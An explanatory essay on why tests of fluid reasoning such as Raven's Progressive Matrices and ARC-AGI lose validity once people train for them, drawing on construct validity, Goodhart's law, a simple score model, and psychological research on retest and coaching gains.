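# Why benchmarks of general reasoning lose validity once they become targets

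## What a test of fluid reasoning claims to measure

Fluid reasoning means solving new problems by working out their rules, with little help from learned knowledge. Psychologists have tested it since the 1930s with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of figures. Since 2019 AI researchers have had a comparable test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), in which the test-taker works out how one coloured grid turns into another. AI researchers call such a test a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems.

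A test of fluid reasoning uses a few dozen or a few hundred puzzles to represent an open-ended range of problems that the test-taker has never seen. Hardly anyone cares about the puzzles themselves; the score matters as evidence about that range. Once people start working to raise the score, that evidence can weaken, because they may get better at the puzzles without getting better at much else. How much it weakens depends on what the score meant beforehand and which claim it is used to support.

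### How a Raven item works

John Raven studied under Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who argued that one general ability underlies performance on every kind of mental test. Raven wanted puzzles in which the test taker must infer a rule from examples. The version for able adults, the Advanced Progressive Matrices, has a set of 12 items, which test takers often use as practice, and a main set of 36. Each item is a grid of three rows and three columns with the bottom right cell empty, and the test taker picks the missing piece from eight options.

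Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, explain the format with an item built like one of the easiest in the test. Every cell contains a geometric figure with lines through it. Each row has one diamond, one triangle and one square, in varying order, and one cell each with dark, striped and clear lines. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and slanting in the bottom row. The bottom row already has its triangle and diamond, so the missing figure must be a square. By the same elimination, its lines must be dark, and they must slant because they are in the bottom row. Only one of the eight alternatives meets all three conditions. Some others meet only some of them, and two would tempt a test-taker who had found only the rule for the figures.

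Five types of rule, by Carpenter and colleagues' count, cover almost all the items in the advanced test:

- Constant in a row: a feature stays the same along the row and changes down the column, like the direction of the lines above.
- Quantitative pairwise progression: something grows or shrinks by a step from cell to cell, as when a row has one black square, then two, then three.
- Figure addition or subtraction: the figures in two of the cells, put together or taken away from each other, give the figure in the last.
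- Distribution of three values: three variants of a feature each appear once in the row, like the diamond, triangle and square.
- Distribution of two values: a figure appears in two cells of the row and is absent from the remaining one.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, for reasons Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025) explain in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*. A test taker can spot a progression by comparing neighbouring cells, but has to consider all three cells at once for addition and the two distribution rules. In a distribution of two values, the test taker also has to match a figure with a gap.

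Items also get harder as the number of rules increases. Carpenter and colleagues had twelve students solve 34 items while talking aloud, with an eye tracker following their gaze. The students found the rules one at a time, and the number of rules in an item accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between items. The researchers concluded that stronger takers can induce more abstract rules and keep track of more goals at once in working memory. They tested the point about goals with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that looks nothing like a matrix, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. They taught 45 students a strategy for it that requires a lot of goal-tracking. The students' errors on the puzzle correlated 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test, nearly as high as the correlation between two sittings of Raven's test. The sample was small and came entirely from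 colleges. Still, a test of general ability needs results like this one, in which scores on one set of puzzles predicted performance on another with different figures and rules.

### Why psychologists trusted the matrices

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Spearman explained this pattern with a general factor, g, that the tests share. Researchers extract g by factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces a table of correlations to a few underlying variables. A test's g loading is the correlation between its scores and g. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores that g accounts for, which is about half for a test with a loading of 0.7. Researchers still disagree about what g consists of. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later researchers have proposed other explanations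 such as mental speed, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts.

Raven's matrices earned their reputation through correlations of this kind. Carpenter and colleagues describe maps, drawn by other psychologists in the 1980s, that place mental tests closer together the more strongly their scores correlate. On a map based on 241 high-school students, the simple tests lay around the edge, clustered by whether they used words, numbers or shapes. The complex reasoning tests, including Raven's, lay in the middle and correlated with one another whatever their content. A single wordless test with a 40-minute limit seemed to measure what would otherwise take a whole battery of tests. Lozano and colleagues report that many experts came to consider the advanced version the best measure of general intelligence.

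Some went further and called the test a pure measure of g, which *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015) disputes. A pure measure would need a very high g loading, no overlap with any narrower family of tests and almost no variation peculiar to itself, and the research on whether Raven's meets these conditions is very mixed. In *Searching for G*, Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido (2019) report a more favourable result for a twelve-item short form, which they found to measure essentially one thing, and g reliably, under a suitable statistical model. Lozano and colleagues cite two correlations that give the sceptics some support. The advanced matrices correlate 0.78 with another matrix test built on the same five rule types, but only 0.48 with a broad battery that has a high g loading. The comparison is rough because the figures may come from different samples, but it suggests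 that matrix tests share something that they do not share with mental tests in general.

All of this evidence comes from comparing people. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, so psychologists can treat a matrix score as a sign of broader ability. Computer programs need not show the same pattern, because someone could write a program that solves every Raven item and can do nothing else.

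### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a theory of AI testing around the difficulty of inferring general ability from skill at a particular task. He starts with chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general capacity for learning, and we can fairly infer that capacity from their play. We can't make the same inference about a machine that acquired its skill in another way. When IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human cognition.

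Chollet argues that developers can produce skill on any task they know in advance by supplying either built-in knowledge or training data. In the first case, an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ-test item and writes the solution as a program. The program then gets the items right, but the only intelligence involved was the engineer's. In the second case, a program stores a vast number of situations, each with a good response, and meets any new situation by copying the response to the most similar one stored. Given unlimited training data, such a lookup table could master any video game, but it would handle situations unlike those it had stored as poorly as when it started. Chollet's practical example is OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion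 level had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. A system is more intelligent the less prior knowledge and experience it needs to become good at a range of tasks, and tasks that differ more from what it has already met count for more. His formal definition distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces for a given task. In a training phase, the system meets situations from the task, gets feedback and revises its program. In an evaluation phase, the program is fixed and is tested on new situations. The evaluation score measures the program's skill, while the system's intelligence depends on how much prior knowledge and experience it needed to produce that program. A fair comparison between two systems therefore requires tasks that both can learn, a level of skill that both can reach and similar prior knowledge.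 The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that level with less experience.

Chollet does not present this as the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. The argument about buying skill does not depend on the definition, only on the premise that success on problems somebody prepared for is weak evidence of success on unforeseen ones.

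### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to prevent built-in knowledge or extensive training data from substituting for reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format shared by the benchmark's first two versions. A task has a few worked examples, usually about three, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours. The test taker then gets a new input grid and must build the matching output, including its height and width. Only an exact match counts, and the test taker has two attempts, down from three under the 2019 rules.

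In one task from the 2019 set, worked examples show a diagonal line extending until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off, and the test taker has to draw the same thing happening in a new grid. In another, the test taker counts the objects of each type and picks the most common. Each task has its own rule, so solving the first should not help with the second. The tasks involve no language or facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically have before the age of four. It consists of knowing that objects hold together and persist, knowing that some things act towards goals, and understanding small numbers and simple geometry such as symmetry.

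ARC deliberately resembles Raven's matrices and deliberately differs from them. Someone guessing on a Raven's item has a one in eight chance of being right, but an ARC answer is an entire grid, which is almost impossible to guess. More importantly, five types of rule cover nearly all of Raven's advanced matrices, whereas Chollet wrote the original thousand ARC tasks so that no similarly short list would cover them. In 2019 no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the ARC tasks, but that has since changed.

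An ARC-AGI score is the fraction of tasks solved. It does not measure the taker's prior knowledge or earlier experience, although the definition depends on both. Reading the score as a measure of learning efficiency therefore means assuming that the taker started with little more than core knowledge and had not practised on similar tasks. Chollet says explicitly that such a test cannot fairly compare systems with more extensive prior knowledge, but these systems cannot be identified from the score alone.

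### From a score to a claim

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of the ability in the test's title. The idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who wanted a way to judge tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly. One of their examples is a hypothetical test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and further studies can help show which. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, but not with career aims or social class, ambition starts to look like a poor explanation. The test's validity depends on this chain of inference, which a new result can weaken at any time.

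Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can justify a modest conclusion but not a bold one. They write this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. The most modest inference is from the test items to further items of the same kind. It assumes, among other things, that the system and the test items are independent of each other, which rules out training on them. Extending the conclusion to other tests of the same ability requires evidence that performance holds up on those tests. A conclusion about the ability itself also requires an argument that the tests capture what matters about it. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, they compare such an argument to a bridge, because one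 failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

AI developers have often not shown that a benchmark's scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for this kind of support. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or on no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity. A benchmark's label can also be misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

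With a reasoning test, people tend to draw one of three conclusions from the scores, and each needs different support.

A claim about rank, such as that A reasons better than B, requires only that the scores be in the right order. If preparation has raised every score by ten points, the claim is unaffected.

A claim about level is that A has reached some standard, usually a human one. For this kind of claim, the ten points matter a great deal. The score must also mean the same thing for a machine as for the people who set the standard, and that condition is hard to meet when the machine may have been trained on a million practice puzzles and the people may have seen none.

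A high score on a test of fluid reasoning is supposed to show that the test-taker will also do well on problems unlike those in the test. The test is worth having because of this claim, but a score can be accurate in every other respect without supporting it.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers competed on for years, shows that a benchmark can rank models correctly without reliably measuring how accurate they are. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test images by the original method and ran well-known models on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the old images but kept the same order. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models, which is evidence against blaming it on years of tuning to the old images, and Recht's team attributed it to slight differences in how they had collected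 the pictures. Whatever the cause, the old scores predicted the models' order on the new images but not their accuracy, so Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet as evidence about rankings and are wary of it as evidence about error rates in general.

ImageNet rankings also carried over well to other collections of images, but this shows only limited generality, because the task was always to sort pictures into categories. A test of fluid reasoning has to support predictions about problems that look nothing like its items. The evidence for Raven's matrices is their correlation with different kinds of tests, such as 0.77 with the Tower of Hanoi, among people who had no particular reason to train for the matrices. This evidence doesn't establish whether the correlations would hold among people who had trained for them.

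## How raising a score separates it from the ability

Training can raise a score by improving the ability behind it, or by improving something else that the test happens to reward. A simple model makes the difference easier to follow. Write a test-taker's score as

X = 0.8g + 0.5s + e

Here g is general ability, s is test-specific skill and e is error. Among people, g is the general factor that Spearman described. For AI systems, it stands for whatever general ability the test is supposed to measure. Test-specific skill, such as having memorised the five types of rule in Raven's matrices, raises the score on one kind of test but does not carry over to others. Error covers lucky guesses and careless slips.

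Suppose that g and s are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that e has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.11. The variance of X is then 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 1, and X correlates 0.8 with g. If all three parts follow normal distributions, the average g among test-takers who score x is

average g + (covariance of g and X ÷ variance of X) × (x − average X)

Before anyone trains, test-takers who score x have an average g of 0.8x. For example, those who score 2, which is two standard deviations above average, have an average g of 1.6. The rest of their lead comes from test-specific skill and luck.

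| What changes | Average score | Correlation of score with g | Average g of those who score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Everyone's g rises by 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Everyone's s rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| The variance of s rises to 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.9 |

If everyone's g rises by 1, the average score rises by 0.8. The model predicts the same gap between two groups whose ability differs by 1, so the score accurately reflects the change. The old conversion of 0.8x now slightly underestimates individuals' g, because it assumes an average g of 0.

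If everyone's s rises by 1, scores rise by 0.5 although nobody has become more able. The ranking and the correlation with g stay the same, so a psychologist who checked the test in the usual way, by correlating it with other tests, would find nothing wrong. But a score of 2 now goes with a g of 1.2 instead of 1.6, so anyone who still interprets scores the old way overrates the test-takers. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argues that the traditional ways of validating a high-stakes test are inadequate for validating gains on it, and proposes a separate framework for telling meaningful gains from inflated ones.

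The last row of the table describes developers who invest unequally, some training heavily for the test and others not at all. Test-specific skill now accounts for 57% of the variation in scores, up from 25%. This makes scores less reliable for ranking test-takers as well as for estimating their level of ability. If two test-takers are picked at random, the one with the higher score is the more able about 71% of the time, down from about 80%. This row also keeps the average of s at 0, which understates the problem. If the average rises by 1 as well, a score of 2 goes with a g of only 0.7.

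### What the model assumes

The model treats ability and test-specific skill as interchangeable, so enough of one makes up for any lack of the other. It keeps the weights of 0.8 and 0.5 fixed however much people train, and it has no maximum score, whereas a test with 36 items does. The assumptions that g and s are independent and that training on s does not change g matter more to the argument.

The variables s and g are not independent if able test-takers pick up the tricks of a test faster. In the case of unequal investment, where s has a variance of 4, suppose that s and g correlate 0.5. The score then correlates 0.81 with g, about as well as before anyone trained. The level of the score is still misleading, since a score of 2 goes with a g of about 1.0. The correlation between s and g could also be negative if, for instance, the developers of weaker systems trained hardest to catch up.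 At −0.5, the score correlates only 0.31 with g. Unequal training may therefore leave a ranking nearly intact or almost destroy its accuracy, depending on who trains hardest.

Training on s might also raise g. Suppose training that raises s by 1 also raises g by 0.2. Scores then rise by 0.66. Part of that rise comes from greater ability, but someone who attributed all of it to ability would conclude that g had risen by about 0.8, four times the real gain. The amount of transfer from s to g has to be measured by experiment, separately for people and for machines.

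### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists and social scientists met the problem decades before AI developers did. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. That July, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart never expected people to take the remark seriously. In an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation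 and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In one of his examples, a teaching scheme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose, and the contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that they still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. AI developers face the same question when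 they train a system on puzzles that resemble a test's items but aren't taken from the test.

The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps tell them apart. The model above leaves out this failure because it has no maximum score where people could bunch up.

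Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but less careful. Goodhart described only a tendency, and in the model, training everyone equally leaves the ranking intact. Campbell's version adds that putting money and talent into s takes them away from g, a loss that the score doesn't show.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants. They call anyone who relies on a measure to pursue a goal a "regulator." For a reasoning test, the regulators are the people who use its scores to find or encourage general ability.

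In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest measure also picks a lot of noise. The closest equivalent for a reasoning score is selection. If an organiser announces the best of many entries, the winner has probably been lucky, and the record rises without any system having improved. The match is loose because selection doesn't change any entry's score or the relationship between scores and ability. The conversion of 0.8x already allows for this effect, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat and advises "just use Bayes". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about.

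*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post in which Garrabrant introduced the four variants, adds that under regressional Goodhart the option with the highest score is still the best choice, even if its score overstates its value. That holds for normally distributed noise but not for every kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. In the score model, a long-tailed s would mean that a few developers had trained for the test far more than everyone else. The very highest scores would then come almost entirely from s, and a record score could be worse evidence of ability than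 a good but lower one.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure takes extreme values, in conditions unlike those in which people observed its link to the goal. Basketball players tend to be tall, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. A reasoning score can go wrong in this way when a computer program takes the test, because psychologists worked out the correlation between matrix scores and other abilities by testing people. Nobody knows whether the weights in the model are still 0.8 and 0.5 for a program. Because the unusual thing here is the test-taker rather than the score, a program with a middling score may be as far outside the conditions in which the test was validated as one with a perfect score.

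The variant closest to training is *causal* Goodhart, in which someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and changes its relationship to the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. The crudest form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, is changing the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. An AI system trained on data that includes a test's answers comes close to this, because its score can rise without any change in its reasoning.

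They also describe a subtler case in which a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills that help on two different tests. The correlation between the tests is then likely to fall, because pupils differ less in one of the things that raised their scores on both. If two tests follow the score model's formula with the same g and s but separate errors, and the teacher brings every pupil to the same level of s, the correlation between the tests falls as expected, from 0.89 to 0.85. But the correlation of each test with g rises from 0.80 to 0.92. Thorough and equal coaching would therefore make each test better at ranking pupils by ability, though worse at measuring how able they are. So a falling correlation between tests does not prove that they rank pupils less accurately.

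Garrabrant says one can recognise causal Goodhart because it disappears when one only selects cases that already score high and does nothing to raise their scores. Developers who finished a system before a test existed cannot have trained it for that test, so its score is free of this problem, though its training may still have included similar puzzles by accident.

Causal Goodhart doesn't quite fit most training, because in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition the regulator intervenes, whereas the people who train AI systems for a test are usually not the people who rely on its scores. When someone else intervenes for their own reasons, the case is *adversarial* Goodhart. Their model of one form of it, the "cobra effect", fits test-specific skill very well. The name comes from a story, possibly invented, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began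 to breed cobras to collect it. In the model, the agent finds a cause of the measure that was constant or unnoticed when the regulator chose the measure, and increases it. Skill at grid puzzles, for example, mattered little to anyone until there was a prize for it.

The term "adversarial" fits poorly here because it suggests bad faith, and a developer may train a system on a million puzzles sincerely believing that puzzles teach reasoning. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the category is too broad to be much use and that, unlike the others, it is defined by agents rather than by statistics. This seems right for reasoning tests. A single training run can easily be both adversarial and causal, since the first term describes who raised the score and why, and the second describes how they did it.

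### Why tests of novelty are more exposed

A teacher who drills pupils in spelling before a spelling test is doing what the test is meant to encourage. The test words are a sample of all the words pupils ought to know, so as long as the teacher doesn't drill only those words, a higher score reflects a real gain in the skill the test claims to measure. Chollet accepts that for AI, too, performance on a task is a perfectly good measure of success when the task is all anyone wants from the system.

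A test of fluid reasoning loses validity when test-takers prepare for it, because it requires unfamiliar problems, and whether a problem is unfamiliar depends partly on what the test-taker has seen before. Preparation can have this effect even if it doesn't include the test's own items. Practising other words leaves a spelling test valid, but practising other puzzles of the same type removes some of the novelty that a reasoning test requires. Chollet points out that psychologists assume people do not practise for intelligence tests, and that this condition is hard to enforce for machines.

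With machines, the developer's history matters too. Chollet distinguishes a system's ability to handle situations new to the system from its ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. He calls the latter "developer-aware generalization" and argues that an intelligence test for machines has to measure it. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies of the sort found in IQ tests. Evans already knew this type of problem when he wrote the program, even if the particular problems were new to it.

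Training also changes the kind of generalisation that a test measures. Chollet uses "local generalisation" for handling new examples of a familiar task, such as classifying unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks, including situations that the developers could not foresee. A developer who trains a system on enough practice puzzles can turn a test of broad generalisation into a test of local generalisation without changing its items. The score would then be an accurate measure of local generalisation, which is much less interesting.

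Psychologists usually guard against test-specific skill by using a battery of different tests. In the model, the average of ten tests, each with its own independent s and e, correlates 0.97 with g, because the test-specific skills mostly cancel out. But they cancel out only if nobody trains for the tests. If a developer trains for all ten and raises each s by 1, the average score rises by 0.5, just as it would on a single test. Chollet makes the same criticism of AI benchmarks that combine many tasks. Developers know all the tasks in advance, so adding more tasks widens the range of skills tested but still doesn't test the ability to acquire skills.

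### Whether a good enough test would produce the ability

Some AI researchers argue instead that if a test really does require general ability, people who work to raise the score will have to build that ability, so everyone should want them to train for the test. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, took this view furthest by proposing that AI should in large part be "Psychometric AI", the project of building systems that score well on intelligence tests. They expected readers to find this absurdly narrow, and answered that some of the tests are much richer than people think.

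This reply has some merit. Benchmarks have driven a lot of progress, as Chollet says himself, and a benchmark can remain a useful target after it has stopped being a reliable measure. But if a "good enough" test means one that only a generally able system could pass, the reply is true by definition, and we still need to know whether any actual test is good enough.

In the model, a unit of g adds 0.8 to the score and a unit of s adds 0.5, so a developer who cares only about the score will spend on s whenever a unit of g costs more than 1.6 times as much. If a better test reduced the weight of s to 0.1, the developer would choose s only when g cost more than eight times as much. That would be a large improvement, but it might not be enough, because developers know how to produce practice puzzles in bulk and nobody knows what it would cost to improve general ability. The reply holds only if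 improving general ability is the cheapest way to raise the score, which depends on developers' methods as well as on the test.

Chess is a precedent. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities that psychologists had found people use in chess, including planning, search and several kinds of learning. He hoped that progress on chess would bring progress on all of them. Deep Blue later won without most of them, by using a shortcut that studying human play could not have ruled out.

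Chollet hoped that ARC would be different. He suggested that a program that solved it at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He based this partly on evidence that people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks, the same kind of evidence that had misled Newell. He called his own claims "highly speculative" and named Newell's hopes for chess as the precedent for how they might fail. He planned public competitions to test them, expecting competitors to quickly discover any unintelligent shortcut that could solve ARC.

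## What retesting and coaching do to Raven-style scores

People retook and prepared for reasoning tests long before anyone gave such tests to AI systems. According to research cited in *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007), as many as a quarter to a half of applicants for jobs and courses take a cognitive test more than once. Scores usually rise when people retake the same test or an equivalent one, which psychologists call a retest gain. Psychologists have also studied coaching, which means instruction, practice and feedback aimed at raising the score on a particular test. The score model left open how unequally people benefit from training and how much of the benefit reaches general ability. Psychologists have run experiments on both questions with human test-takers.

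### How much scores rise

Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 50 studies of cognitive tests, with 134,436 participants, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations on retesting. This would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 60th percentile, or add about four points to an IQ score.

The average covers very different kinds of preparation. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, collect the following figures from several meta-analyses and large studies:

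| Preparation | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Retaking the identical test | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Retaking the test in an alternate form | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Getting to know the format, without practice | negligible |
| Practising sample items | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Coaching by an instructor | 0.33 to 0.64 |

Coaching normally includes practice, and it raises scores only a little more than practising alone. Sommer and Arendasy attribute the difference to feedback, formal instruction and better pacing.

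The lower figure for alternate forms doesn't necessarily show that people gain partly by remembering answers, because some alternate forms differ from the original test much more than others. Test designers distinguish the features that make an item easy or hard, such as the rules in a matrix, from surface features, such as the shapes that follow those rules. Sommer and Arendasy report that when an alternate form changes only the surface features, the gain is often almost the same as on the identical test. Whatever people learned about the rules, or about how to look for them, works just as well when pentagons replace diamonds.

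Gains are larger when the second test follows soon after the first, but they remain noticeable after several years. They also tend to level off with repeated testing. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies with a total of 153,185 participants and found no further improvement after the third sitting.

Few of those studies went beyond three sittings, so Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, gave people a matrix test seven times, three or four days apart. Each sitting had 13 new items of matched difficulty. The 225 people in the main analysis gained 0.72 standard deviations between the first two sittings and smaller amounts up to the fourth, then stopped improving. Their average score rose from 7.7 correct items to 9.9. The first gain is about three times the usual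 figure for an alternate form, probably in part because the software told participants after each item whether they had got it right. The researchers also statistically removed measurement error, which makes the gain look larger than it would in raw scores.

Not every test plateaus so early. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) followed 203 people who took a broad test battery three times. Average scores rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest, for a total gain of about 20 points by the third sitting. Gains were largest on memory tasks and smallest on creativity tasks.

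### What people learn

*Mechanisms and Implications of Retest Effects in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices* (Neaton, 2023) separated memory for answers from knowledge of how to find them. In the study, 555 undergraduates completed two online sessions about a week apart. One group took the same 18-item form of Raven's advanced test twice, another took two different forms, and a control group did an unrelated task in the first session. If students were remembering answers, those who saw the same items again should have gained more, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. The gains were small, accounting for 0.3% of the variation in scores, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest contribution from memory. *How to get really smart* (2011) reports a similar result from 189 people who took computer-generated matrix tests. Training raised their scores more than retesting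 alone did, but it made little difference whether they saw identical or parallel items.

Teaching people the rules can raise scores much more than retesting does, as we would expect if people mostly learn rules and ways of finding them. Schneider, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video*, ran two experiments, one with 112 psychology students and one with 229 trainee teachers. Everyone first took an intelligence test. Half then watched a video of less than 14 minutes that explained a set of matrix rules, while the rest watched an irrelevant video of similar length. Students who had learned the rules then scored at least 1.19 standard deviations higher on a matrix test than the control group. The average student taught the rules would have beaten about 88% of the control group.

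That is equivalent to about 18 IQ points. A 15-minute video can't raise intelligence by that much, so nearly all of the difference must be test-specific skill. Yet the matrix scores correlated with the earlier intelligence test about equally well in both groups, at roughly 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. This looks very much like the case in the score model where everyone's s rises by the same amount. But the experiments were too small to show that the ranking stayed the same. With about 115 people in each group, the correlation in the second experiment could have fallen from 0.40 to 0.20 without the difference being statistically significant.

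Teaching fewer rules can sometimes help more than teaching all of them. Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, taught 287 people either no rules, two easy ones, two difficult ones or all four. The group taught only the difficult rules did best, with a median of 95% of rules solved, compared with 92% for the group taught all four and 88% for the untaught group. It also did better than the untaught group on the easy rules, which neither group had been taught. The researchers suggest that people who learned all four paid less attention to the difficult ones, which matter most. The untaught group's high score left much less room for improvement than in most coaching studies.

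Scores still correlate with intelligence tests after people watch a video about the rules, which is surprising because the video leaves them much less to work out. *How Knowing the Rules Affects Solving the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices Test* (Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn, 2015) offers a possible explanation. It builds on two processes that Carpenter and colleagues had identified, discovering rules and keeping track of goals in working memory. If teaching the rules removes the need for discovery, scores should depend more on working memory. In three experiments, the scores of people who knew the rules still correlated strongly with their working memory capacity. In two of the three, the correlation was significantly higher than among people who had to find the rules themselves.

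Working memory is closely related to general intelligence, so a test that has come to depend more on working memory can still rank people much as before. An unchanged correlation with an intelligence test is less reassuring than it seems, because the test may still predict other scores after it has largely stopped requiring the process psychologists wanted it to measure. This hardly affects claims about how people rank, but it seriously weakens a claim that the test-taker can discover rules in an unfamiliar kind of problem.

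Loesche and colleagues also recorded eye movements in a fourth experiment and found that people who knew the rules were more likely to work out the missing piece from the matrix before looking for it among the options. Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015) used eye movements to estimate how much of the retest gain on Raven's advanced test came from such changes in strategy. Neaton cites their work among the evidence that strategy can account for most of the gain.

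Without a teacher or feedback, people seem to learn little during a single sitting. Lozano and colleagues looked for such learning in the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 matrix items built from Carpenter's five types of rule. Their model let the difficulty of each rule change for a person according to how often that person had already met it. Only the progression rule became easier for the recruits in general. Addition and subtraction became easier for 19% of them and harder for the rest. Two other rules became harder for everyone, which the researchers attribute to fatigue or loss of interest. None of the models they tried fitted the answers well, so the percentages are rough. An earlier analysis of Raven's advanced test had found that every rule became harder as the test went on.

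The recruits who got better at addition and subtraction during the test also tended to do better on a separate battery of ability tests, although the correlation was only 0.25. Some of what looks like practice within a test may therefore be part of the ability the test is meant to measure. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, and by that definition a recruit who picks up a rule after seeing it twice deserves a higher score. But a recruit who learned the rule from a video the day before would get the same marks without having shown that efficiency.

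### Three explanations for the gains

The most optimistic explanation of retest gains is that solving the puzzles improves people's reasoning. If so, the second score is as valid as the first, and people should also do better on other reasoning tests.

A different explanation for the gains is that first scores underestimate ability, because people new to a test may be nervous or may not understand what to do. If a second attempt removes these obstacles, the second score is more accurate. Gains should then be largest at the second sitting, particularly among anxious people, and second scores should correlate better with other tests than first scores do.

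Finally, people may learn skills specific to the test, such as ruling out wrong options without solving the puzzle. In that case the second score is a worse measure of ability than the first, and the gain should be large on tests with similar items and small or absent on other tests.

The evidence for the first explanation is poor. According to Sommer and Arendasy, gains on practised tests do not seem to extend to broader abilities. The size of the gains also depends on how closely the practice items resemble the test items. If practice improved reasoning in general, this resemblance should matter much less.

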